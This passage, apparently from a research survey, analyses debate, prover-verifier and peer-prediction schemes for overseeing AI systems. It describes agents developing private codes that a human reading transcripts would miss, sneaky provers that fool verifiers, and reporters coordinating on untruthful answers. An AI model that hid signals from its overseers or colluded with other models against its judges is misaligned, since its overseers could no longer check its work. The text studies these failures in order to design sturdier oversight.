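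Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift. They measured loss of fluency by the probability an ordinary language model assigns to the message, and loss of literal accuracy by the probability a captioning model assigns to it given the picture it describes. In the third kind, pragmatic drift, the listener takes a message to mean something that people wouldn't. The researchers estimated this from the gap between the trained listener's success and that of human listeners.

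Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is fluent and true. In another experiment, the speaker could choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture. When training adjusted only how the speaker chose captions, its partner picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted how both agents processed images, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one, so the sentence evidently had some extra meaning for the two agents.

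These agents were tiny by current standards. A modern language model has a much stronger tendency to write normal English, which should make garbled messages less likely. That tendency protects less against something like the hat caption, where the speaker only has to choose one normal sentence over another.

### Why an accurate code is still a failure

A private code can make the judge highly accurate and still defeat the purpose of an oversight game. In the two-word example, a person reading the transcripts would see ordinary arguments and have no reason to notice the first word.

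The judge has also stopped checking anything. It just reports the debater's opinion, so its agreement is no further evidence that the answer is right. It repeats the debater's mistakes and has no defence if the debater starts to mislead. Similarly, Anil and colleagues' verifier trained with a cooperative prover and then accepted every false case from a hostile one.

A code can also break when one of the players changes. Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. Agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method. In one pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second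 card". Testing an agent with its usual partner would not have revealed the problem, even on new deals.

### Would an opponent break the code?

A code that works only if the speaker is honest fails when the speaker is adversarial. If the debater in the two-word example wants acceptance whether or not its answer is right, it will always say "clearly", and the judge learns to ignore the word. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover would likewise copy any phrase that the helpful prover used as a signal.

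Cao and colleagues' negotiation experiment fits this account, because only the agents that shared their rewards learned to communicate with arbitrary symbols. People could not understand their code. In one transcript, the first agent sent the symbol 3 six times and the second replied "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4".

An opponent can also help by examining what the speaker left out. Yu and colleagues added an adversary, a third network that predicted the label from the words the generator had not selected, and rewarded the generator when this network did badly. A generator that signals with punctuation leaves the informative words for the third network to use. The match with human annotations recovered from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by only about one point. A debater who points out omitted evidence would play a similar role. But the adversary doesn't control how the predictor interprets the selected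 words, so the generator and predictor could still share a code even when the selection is sensible.

A private code can survive between players with opposed interests if neither can misuse it. In the proof game, the prover and judge could settle on writing proofs in a notation that only they understand. A prover with a wrong answer would gain nothing from the notation, because no valid proof of that answer exists in any notation. The judge would be right every time, but people couldn't confirm this. A debating opponent who had learned the notation could attack errors made in it, but would have no reason to return to English if the judge understood both equally well.

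The way training assigns rewards can also remove the opposition between the debaters. Suppose one model plays Alice, Bob and the judge, and training credits everything it writes with the sum of all three rewards. Alice's and Bob's rewards cancel out, which leaves only the judge's reward for accuracy. The model would then gain from any code that helps the judge find the right answer, even when it is playing the losing side. Crediting each role only with its own reward removes this incentive.

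### Holding messages to ordinary language

A common safeguard is to penalise a model for moving away from the language model it started as. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for each message differ from the original model's. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, this penalty raised people's success from 62% to 69%, but people still understood the speaker less well than they understood a speaker trained only on captions.

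Such a penalty may not prevent a small code, which requires little divergence from the starting model. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the starting model opens with "clearly" and "plainly" equally often. Without information, the judge is correct 60% of the time. If one word comes to signal a right answer and the other a wrong one, the judge is correct 100% of the time, a gain of 0.4 per message. Always using a word that the starting model used half the time gives a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69, so the code increases net reward unless the penalty's weight is above 0.58. At that weight, always making a good argument that the starting model made one time in ten would incur a penalty of 1.3, which exceeds the reward for a correct verdict.

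Lee and colleagues instead rewarded English to which a separate language model assigned high probability. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered from 12.4 to 21.6. But as they point out, an agent could still use a fluent sentence like "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They added a reward for English that helped another model find the matching image, which raised the score to 23.7. With a language model trained on image captions rather than Wikipedia text, the two rewards together raised it to 26.2, close to the original 27.2. The German score was also higher than without any constraints, so the constraints didn't hurt the task. But the method needed pictures that showed what each sentence should mean, and a debate about a hard research question has no equivalent.

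Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, took an approach based on how languages pass between generations. In the translation game, it repeats these steps:

1. Copy the current English-writing agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task for a short time.
3. Have the teacher translate many French captions into English.
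4. Train the student to imitate those translations, but only briefly.
5. Train the partner to understand the new student, whose weights stay fixed during this step.

The brief imitation is meant to pass on regular patterns but not the oddities the teacher has just picked up. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. With this method, the German score rose by 12.6 points with no loss in the English score, while ordinary task training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Freezing the English-writing agent prevented drift altogether but raised the German score by only 5.3 points.

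The method needs tuning, because a teacher that trains too long drifts before the student copies it. It also has to continue throughout training. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary training, the English deteriorated rapidly while the German kept improving. Mixing the task reward with continued practice on human translations was simpler, but with enough practice to stop the drift, the German score was 0.9 to 3.6 points lower than with seeded iterated learning. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that the mixed method can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning fits human text less well. It combines the two methods.

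### Training for unfamiliar partners

Changing partners during training makes a code between two players less useful, but a group that trains together can still adopt a shared code. Hu and colleagues trained a population of Hanabi agents, and they still scored poorly when paired with agents from other training runs. Partners have to use different conventions, and adding more partners doesn't ensure that they do.

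Hu and colleagues' own method, other-play, creates the differences artificially. In one example, two strangers must each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different ones, and two strangers who pick among the nine at random score 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one that stands out.

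Other-play finds that lever by randomly relabelling the partner's strategy in every round. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, training maximises:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

A convention that depends on arbitrary labels fails under most relabellings, so a debater gets little reward for using it. In the two-word example, randomly swapping "clearly" and "plainly" would make them useless as signals, so the debater would have to persuade the judge with the rest of its message.

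Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with relabelled card colours, a method called other-play. This raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32, and an extra task of predicting which cards were playable raised it to 22.07. Agents' scores with the partners they had trained with hardly changed. Twenty people averaged 15.75 with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading agent trained by ordinary self-play. Some private conventions survived because they didn't depend on specific colours. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

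The designer has to know which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that finding these relabellings is computationally hard. They got competitive results without using them by training a series of agents together, each learning to respond to the one a level below. Hu and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this idea without success. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn the symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabelling. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies the problem in language models and includes a small card game with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, much like the lever game.

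Other-play can't treat all words as interchangeable, because "yes" and "no" mean different things to a human reader. A developer could instead randomise only what should carry no meaning, such as the order of the answers, their labels, or the choice between synonyms. An independent model could vary the synonyms by paraphrasing each message before the judge reads it. Paraphrasing might lose precise wording that a valid argument needs, and it wouldn't remove a code based on which true facts the debater mentions.

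### Keeping the judge fixed

A judge that doesn't change can't learn a new code. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, froze it, and used it to reward four kinds of speaker. People understood three of the four 1 to 6 percentage points better than they understood speakers that had trained alongside their listener, and the fourth 3 points worse. Each figure rests on about 400 human judgments, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

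The speaker can still learn to exploit a fixed judge, as Chen and Pan's image generator did, though this isn't a code that speaker and judge have both learned. A fixed judge also can't learn to follow better arguments as the debaters improve. Occasionally replacing it with a stronger judge trained on independent material would allow some progress without letting the judge adapt to the debaters' messages.

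## Does fixing the judge's rule before the provers adapt remove bad equilibria?

Fixing the judge's rule first removes the bad equilibria if the judge has a complete and sound rule available and chooses its rule knowing how the prover will respond. In the proof game, such a judge is always right. Neural-network training only approximates this order of play, so it can still end at a bad outcome.

### Commitment in the proof game

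Suppose 60% of the prover's answers are right and it currently sends no proofs. The judge accepts every answer that has a proof, and accepts an answer without one with probability q. If the judge treats the prover's behaviour as fixed, its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2q. The judge therefore does best by setting q to 1 and accepting everything, which is the pooling equilibrium.

Now suppose the judge has to announce q before the prover chooses, and can't change it afterwards. For any q below 1, a proof raises the chance of acceptance, so the prover attaches one to every right answer. The judge then accepts all the right answers and a share q of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.4q. It does best by announcing q = 0, which gives 100% accuracy. This works whatever share of answers is right, because an answer has a proof exactly when it is right.

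The judge must be committed to the strict rule because the rule performs poorly until the prover adapts. At first the judge rejects everything and is right only 40% of the time, so a judge that could change its rule would go back to accepting everything.

Commitment also helps if the prover can fake proofs. In the earlier example, 40% of answers were right, faking a proof lowered the prover's payoff by 0.3, and the judge couldn't tell fakes from real proofs. Without commitment, the judge was right 60% of the time. If the judge instead commits to accepting slightly less than 30% of proofs and rejecting every answer without one, faking is never worthwhile, so every proof is real. The judge is right about all the wrong answers and just under 30% of the right ones, or about 72% overall. It has to reject most proofs even though it knows they are real, because accepting more would make faking worthwhile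 again. An uncommitted judge would not do this, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues worked out how the order of events affects the result. In their game, the verifier gives each possible answer a probability, and training reduces two losses:

verifier's loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct answer)

prover's loss = average of −log(probability given to "yes")

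The verifier and the prover each choose a strategy, meaning a full set of network weights, and at some point they learn which problem they face. They can choose at the same time or either can go first, and they can learn the problem before, between or after their choices, which gives eight possible orders. The table shows, for each order, whether a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium and whether every equilibrium is such a protocol.

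| Order | Good protocol is an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is good | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | Verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Prover sends only noise |
| The four orders in which the verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | No | Verifier already has the answer |

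A verifier that sees the problem before choosing its strategy can choose to always output that problem's answer. It is then right without reading any proof, but its strategy is useless for other problems. A network that memorises its training problems fails in a similar way.

If the prover chooses first, it does best by telling the verifier nothing. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the claim is false, and the prover's loss, −log 0, is infinite. If the messages are noise, the verifier always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 1 (in base 2). Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic.

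This failure depends on how the game scores the prover. If the prover's reward were the probability the judge gives to "yes", the reward would average 0.5 whether or not the messages were informative. With yes-or-no verdicts, a prover that moves first in the proof game would choose to send proofs if 40% of its answers were right, because the judge would otherwise reject every answer. If 60% were right, it would withhold them.

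### Why a verifier that moves first chooses well

Anil and colleagues assume that at least one rule available to the verifier is complete and sound. The argument then has three steps:

1. If the verifier commits to a complete and sound rule, the prover can get true claims accepted by proving them and can't get false ones accepted at all. It therefore proves the true ones, and the verifier makes no errors.
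2. If the verifier commits to any other rule, it makes errors. Either the prover can't get some true claim accepted, or it can get some false claim accepted and will do so.
3. A verifier that foresees both responses chooses a complete and sound rule.

With simultaneous play, the second step fails. A verifier that ignores the prover makes errors, but it can't reduce them by changing only its own rule, because the prover's messages contain no useful information.

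The first step also needs a small added assumption, that the verifier never assigns a probability of exactly 0. If it gave every false claim a probability of 0, the average loss would be infinite whatever the prover did, so the prover would have no reason to prove the true claims either. Anil and colleagues prevented this in training with label smoothing, which penalises complete certainty.

### When simultaneous training still works

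Anil and colleagues also analysed gradient descent in a small game called the binary erasure channel. The prover sees a 0 or a 1 and always wants the verifier to answer "1". It can send one message only when it sees a 1, which proves that it saw a 1, and another only when it sees a 0. It can send the remaining messages in either case.

Ordinary gradient descent on the two losses provably leads the prover to prove every 1, even though neither player moves first. The proof requires that the prover initially sends every permitted message at least occasionally and that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

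In the yes-or-no proof game, by contrast, a fast-learning judge made pooling more likely. The results differ because the verifier here reports a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the prover can always gain by proving one more 1, as with the probability-reporting judge described earlier.

The result reverses if the prover's updates take the verifier's reaction into account, because each proof makes the verifier more doubtful of messages without one. Suppose half the inputs are 1s and the prover sends the same uninformative message whenever it doesn't send a proof. Its average loss is 1.19 if it proves half of the 1s, but 1 if it proves none. Anil and colleagues show that gradient descent leads a prover that anticipates the verifier's reaction to stop sending proofs. So simultaneous training works here partly because the prover's updates ignore that reaction.

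### Freezing the verifier as a test

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues alternated between updating the prover and the verifier and looked for a Nash equilibrium, because training the verifier as a true leader takes too much computation. They then tested whether the verifier had learned a rule that a leader would choose.

High accuracy during training wasn't enough to show this, because the verifier might have learned to spot false claims by some habit of its own prover that a different prover wouldn't have. They therefore froze the verifier and trained the prover against it for 500 more steps. Separately, they attacked the frozen verifier by using a numerical optimiser to adjust the messages directly, making them as convincing as possible.

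They did this for the erasure channel, with 16 possible messages, and for finding a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image. Verifiers trained in the game had a precision of 1.0 in every test except direct optimisation of the messages in the image task, where it was 0.99. Verifiers trained with cooperative provers had a precision of 0.0 in every test. Both kinds of verifier accepted every true claim.

Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true. Half the claims were true, so a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5. The captions also call the measure specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which fits the figure of 0.0.

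These results show that training can reach a sound protocol, but not how reliably. The image figures come from the best point in the best of four runs, and performance fluctuated throughout training. To stop the verifier from ignoring the prover, Anil and colleagues trained the image prover to solve the task beforehand, so that its first messages would carry some information, and in the erasure task they updated the verifier five times for each prover update.

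### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for their game with helpful and sneaky provers. A helpful prover's solution fits its role if it is right, and a sneaky prover's solution fits if it is wrong. The theorem requires that any solution that fits the role get a higher reward than any that doesn't, and that, among those that fit, more convincing solutions get a higher reward. It also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss and that the provers can produce any solution. Under these conditions, a verifier that moves first ends up complete and sound.

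In each round of training, Kirchner and colleagues train a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers, freeze it, and train a fresh prover against it. The prover therefore adapts to a fixed rule, as it would to a committed judge. But the verifier learns only from past provers and doesn't choose its rule by anticipating the next one. The researchers also balance right and wrong solutions in the verifier's training data, which by itself makes accepting everything a poor strategy.

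The verifiers became harder to fool over five rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with three kinds of newly trained sneaky prover. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three throughout the 8,000-step attacks. Two of the attacks kept succeeding until the last round against a verifier with a thousandth of the compute. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds.

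However, the reward that fits the theorem worked worse than one that breaks its conditions. The first reward gives a prover the verifier's score if the solution suits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The second also penalises any solution that the verifier scores below average, even if it suits the role. Under the first reward, the two provers soon wrote in such different styles that a very small network could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors, though they may not have tuned the first reward well.

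Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

Training for clear solutions also gave lower accuracy than training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* avoids this loss by training a solver only for accuracy and having a separate translator make its solutions checkable. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer. On grade-school math, the solver scored 57.0%, the solver and translator together 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The paper reports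 only two rounds and didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

In a separate theorem for this game, the equilibria with the verifier as leader are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. The proof assumes that the verifier could perfectly classify solutions as right or wrong, in which case it would hardly need a proof from the translator. The training again departed from the theorem, because the translator lost reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, whereas in the theorem it is rewarded for being convincing whether the answer is right or wrong.

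### Verifiers that make mistakes

In practice, a judge may have no perfect rule to commit to. Suppose the prover can prove only a share s of its right answers. If 60% of its answers are right, a judge that accepts only proven answers is correct 40% + 60% × s of the time, which is better than accepting everything only if s is above one third. If 90% are right, s has to be above about 89%. As provers get better at finding right answers, the strict rule is more accurate only if they can also prove nearly all of them. A judge that moves first may therefore choose to accept everything, unless wrong acceptances count for more than wrong rejections.

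Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, studied randomized verifiers that sometimes make mistakes. They call a protocol valid if the worst-case chance of rejecting a true claim and the worst-case chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. They show that with Anil and colleagues' average loss, a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium, even with the verifier as leader. They also argue that an equilibrium need not be valid, but their example overlooks a better reply by the prover.

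An average can still mislead. Suppose two rules both accept every true claim. Rule A catches all false claims except a rare kind, which makes up 1% of them and always gets through. Rule B catches any false claim 60% of the time. A verifier scored on its average error would choose Rule A. But ten independent runs of Rule B would let through only about one in 10,000 false claims of any kind, while no number of runs of Rule A would catch the rare kind.

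Hammond and Adam-Day therefore score both players on worst cases. The verifier's loss is its worst error rate on true claims plus its worst error rate on false ones, and the prover's loss is the verifier's worst error rate on true claims minus its worst error rate on false ones. They prove that, with these losses, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. Their game also lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds, which in theory extends what it can check from NP to PSPACE.

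Finding such an equilibrium is hard for two reasons. First, a sample of problems may not contain the worst case, though a developer could train an adversary to search for it. Second, training the verifier as a leader requires the prover to learn faster than the verifier, so that the prover stays close to its best reply, and each verifier update has to account for how that reply would change. Calculating this change exactly is infeasible for large provers, and one common shortcut may fail to converge. Anil and colleagues instead made five verifier updates per prover update, which let the verifier adapt to the prover.

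Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use these leader-follower methods in their own experiments, so their results don't test the theorem directly. In one experiment, GPT-4o provers helped a smaller verifier, GPT-4o-mini, decide whether programs met their specifications, and half the programs contained a subtle bug. The two protocols in which the verifier could question one or two provers raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

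At first, the lone verifier and the judge in debate drifted towards rejecting programs because the training data included only exchanges in which the verdict had been right, which reinforced an early tendency to reject. Hammond and Adam-Day greatly reduced the drift by replacing some verdicts with the correct label, which also improved every protocol's performance on its hardest cases. These improvements came from the correct labels rather than the order of play.

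### When the prover moves first

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover, Alice, leads and the estimator, Bob, follows. Alice can't profit from splitting her claim into many subclaims that nobody can check, because fixed human judgment settles the final round and payoffs are strictly opposed. Bob can give those subclaims low probabilities, and she can't reliably point to one that is too low.

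Bob chooses his strategy after Alice because the proof builds his from hers. The proof starts with arbitrary probabilities, finds a way Alice could tell them from the truth, corrects for it, and repeats this until she can't. The resulting strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice's if each claim has few subclaims, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good reply exists, but training still has to find it.

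Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can guarantee herself about 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how much errors in subclaims can affect the claim above them. For example, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug, if two thirds of them do. With that ρ and two levels, an honest Alice would average at least 1/64, or 0.0156. If she were right on only 80% of questions, a good Bob could hold her to about 0.0125. A developer might need thousands of debates to detect that gap. If the payoff had a standard deviation of 0.1 between debates, the gap would be twice the standard error after about 4,100 debates.

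Unless Bob is playing well, a high payoff doesn't show that Alice is honest, because a dishonest Alice could score equally well against a weak Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which should help but doesn't guarantee that he will play well. A low payoff is also ambiguous, because Alice may know the right answer but have no argument that is stable enough. The July 2026 version of their main theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

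### Small steps can miss the better rule

Even a judge that correctly anticipates the prover can get stuck if it considers only small changes to its rule. Suppose again that 60% of answers are right and that each proof lowers the prover's payoff by 0.05. The prover then sends proofs only if the judge accepts fewer than 95% of the answers that lack one.

| Unproved answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy before the prover adapts | Accuracy after it adapts |
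|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 97% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| 90% | 58% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 40% | 100% |

A judge that accepts everything loses accuracy if it becomes slightly stricter, even after the prover has fully adapted. It gains only if it lowers its acceptance rate below 95% in one step. Pooling is therefore a local Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning that the judge, which moves first, can't gain with a small change. The gradient methods that Hammond and Adam-Day describe are guaranteed only to reach local equilibria, so they could settle at pooling.

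A developer could avoid this by freezing several very different rules, training a prover against each until it stops improving, and comparing the verdicts with known answers. That takes a full training run for each rule. A strict rule would fail the comparison if the prover never produced a valid proof by chance, because the judge would reject everything and the prover would have no reward to learn from. Training the prover on worked proofs first would give it a starting point.

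## Can rewards for agreement make truth the best-paid equilibrium?

Rewards for agreement can make honest reporting more rewarding than always giving the same answer. But reporters who all swap "right" and "wrong" usually earn as much as honest ones, and those who share an error can earn more.

Economists call such payment schemes peer prediction. They are meant for cases where nobody can check the truth, such as students grading each other's essays or several models judging an answer that no person can verify. Each reporter privately forms a judgment, called its signal, and is paid based only on its own and the others' reports. In this literature, a reporter is truthful if it reports its signal, even when the signal is mistaken.

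### Paying for a match

Suppose two models judge whether answers are right or wrong. Each judges half the answers to be right, and their judgments match 70% of the time. The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives each model a reward of 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise.

If both models are honest, each gets an average reward of 0.7. Honesty is an equilibrium, because when one model judges an answer right, the other agrees with probability 0.7. But if both always say "right", they always match and each gets 1. This is also an equilibrium, and their reports then give no information about whether an answer is right.

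Learners can all end up saying "right" even if most of them start out honest. Suppose models from a large population meet in random pairs, where a share t are honest and the rest always say "right". An honest model earns 0.7t + 0.5(1 − t) on average, and one that always says "right" earns 0.5t + (1 − t). Honest models earn more only if t is above 5/7, or about 71%. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes simulated populations of this kind in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. In some of them, everyone ended up giving the same report even though at least half had started out honest.

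When one judgment is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium at all. Suppose two models each find fault with 10% of answers, and their judgments match on 88%. When one model finds a fault, the other finds one only 40% of the time. The first model is therefore more likely to match the second by reporting "right", so output agreement discourages it from reporting errors.

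### Subtracting agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013, which Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, analyse in a simple form. A reporter gains 1 if its report matches the other's report on the same task, and loses 1 if it matches the other's report on a different task. For the two models that each judge half of the answers right, the average payments are:

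| | Output agreement | With the cross-task correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Both honest** | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Both always say "right"** | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| **Both swap the labels** | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **One honest, one swaps** | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |

Models that always say "right" match as often on different tasks as on the same task, so subtracting the different-task match rate leaves them with no reward. The subtraction also helps when faults are rare. A model that finds a fault and reports it matches the other model's report 40% of the time on the same task and 10% of the time on a different one, so it earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it said "right" instead, it would earn 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

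The correction treats honest and swapped reports the same, so swapping is also an equilibrium, like the private codes described earlier. Feng and colleagues prove that if each reporter uses the same strategy on every task, the game has only three kinds of equilibrium: both reporters are honest, both swap, or both give reports unrelated to their signals.

A little outside information, such as a few answers a developer already knows to be right, is enough to tell honest reports from swapped ones.

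### Choosing the scoring rule

The correction needs several similar tasks. An older scheme from 2005 works with one question, but its designer must know how reporters' signals are related. The scheme turns each report into a forecast of another reporter's report and rewards that forecast using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the highest average reward by giving its true probabilities.

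In an example from Kong and colleagues, diners report whether a restaurant satisfied them. Each diner has the same chance of being satisfied, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 80%. A satisfied diner therefore puts the chance that another diner is satisfied at 62%, and a dissatisfied one puts it at 57%. Under a common scoring rule, if the others are honest, a satisfied diner scores 0.530 on average by telling the truth and 0.524 by lying, so honesty is narrowly an equilibrium. Honest diners score 0.52 on average, but they would score 0.715 if they all claimed to be satisfied.

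This game has seven equilibria: honesty, two in which every diner always gives the same report regardless of signal, and four in which diners choose some of their reports at random. Kong and colleagues prove that every game of this kind with two signals has between seven and nine equilibria. A diner is indifferent between the two reports at one particular probability that another diner reports "satisfied", and this probability determines which equilibria exist. It changes with the scoring rule, which lets them find payments under which honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals.

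Constant reports may still earn the highest reward. To prevent this, Kong and colleagues penalize a reporter whenever all the others give the same report. A reporter can't affect its own penalty, so the penalty lowers the reward for constant reports without changing anyone's incentives or the set of equilibria.

Honest reporters are sometimes unanimous too, so the fine for unanimity works only if the group is large enough, and in one example 30 reporters are enough. With only two reporters, no payments can make honesty the single best-paid equilibrium. One signal also has to be more common than the other, since otherwise reporters who swap the labels could earn as much as honest ones. The two models that each judge half of the answers to be right meet neither condition.

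### Do people find the best-paid equilibrium?

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), tested peer prediction on about 2,000 online workers. In each game's story, children visited a house on Halloween that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately received one sweet and then claimed to have received one kind or the other. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds, and each player saw a summary of the others' past claims.

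Under the first payment scheme, players earned $0.91 on average if all were honest and $1.50 if all claimed M&M's. The share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of games ended in honest play. A second scheme paid the same whether everyone always claimed M&M's or always claimed gummy bears, and players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common.

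Another scheme paid players $0.50 each if they were all honest and $0.15 each if they all gave the same constant report. Fewer than 2% of games then settled on a constant report, but none settled on honesty. Players averaged $0.57, more than honesty would have earned them, because the scheme paid best for agreeing with most of the others but not all of them. If three players claimed M&M's and the fourth claimed gummy bears, the three earned $1.50 each and the fourth $0.10. This isn't an equilibrium, since the fourth player would gain by switching, but it earns the group more than honesty does, even though honesty is the best-paid equilibrium.

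This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people were more truthful when paid a flat fee. Two thirds of the workers who played alone for $0.90 per round were honest throughout. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, concludes that peer prediction made people less truthful by encouraging them to coordinate on untruthful equilibria. That fits the results of the first two schemes, but under the scheme that favoured honesty, hardly any groups reached any equilibrium.

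The experiment was also a hard test for peer prediction because players didn't need to be paid to learn their signals, which took no effort, and the instructions never mentioned that honesty was an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year with more positive results, in which payments encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative reports. They suggest that coordination was harder there because workers had many possible reports.

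### Where learning leads

The cross-task correction does much better with simple learners. In the population where a share t of models are honest and the rest always say "right", an honest model earns 0.2t and the others earn nothing, so honesty spreads from any starting share. Shnayder and colleagues found the same in every two-signal case they simulated, though they left out label swaps. If some models swap labels, honest models earn more than the swappers only when they outnumber them.

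Feng and colleagues proved that, under the correction, a family of learners that respond to their accumulated rewards will end up either all honest or all swapped. Once both learners have earned large rewards from honesty, they choose it more often and earn still more. But low regret alone doesn't guarantee this result, since Feng and colleagues also show that, for any reward rule based on a limited number of recent rounds, two no-regret learners can settle on reports that ignore their signals.

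These results assume that a reporter's signal is either "right" or "wrong". But a model usually has a degree of confidence, which it has to turn into one of two reports. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies reporters who say "high" if their signal is above some threshold. In its main example, a signal is the true quality plus the reporter's own error, and both are normally distributed around 0.

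Suppose the designer asks everyone to say "high" if their signal is above a threshold of 0.1. A reporter with a signal of 0.11 should say "high", but another reporter's signal has only a 48% chance of being above 0.1. Under output agreement, this reporter does better by saying "low". Once reporters near the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises, which gives others the same reason to switch, until everyone says "low". A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the same drift.

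With the cross-task correction, the threshold moves back to 0, and constant reports are unstable. The designer still can't choose the threshold. If a developer wanted models to flag every answer with at least a 20% chance of being wrong, the payments might move the models to a different standard. Frongillo and colleagues show that asking for finer reports, such as low, medium and high, and then converting them to two categories gives the designer a wider choice of thresholds.

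### Peer elicitation games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had one language model answer questions and three others judge whether each answer was right. All four models had about 7 billion parameters. The judges' rewards depended on the determinant of a table showing how often two judges gave each pair of reports. If the table's rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc.

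For the two honest models that match 70% of the time, the table has 0.35 in each cell where they agree and 0.15 in each cell where they don't, so its determinant is 0.35² − 0.15² = 0.1. If one model always says "right", a row or column contains only zeros and the determinant is 0. The scheme splits the tasks into two groups and multiplies the two groups' determinants, so the honest models' reward is proportional to 0.1² = 0.01.

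A judge's reporting strategy multiplies its determinant by p − q, where p is how often it says "right" when it believes the answer is right, and q is how often it says "right" when it believes the answer is wrong. This factor is 1 for honest reports, 0 for constant reports and −1 for swapped labels. The reward is the product of two determinants, so the minus signs cancel, and a judge that swaps its labels gets the same reward as an honest one even if no other judge swaps. Under the cross-task correction, a judge that swaps alone loses reward. Training on the determinant score could even make a judge consistently wrong if it started out saying "right" slightly more often about answers it believed were wrong than about answers it believed were right.

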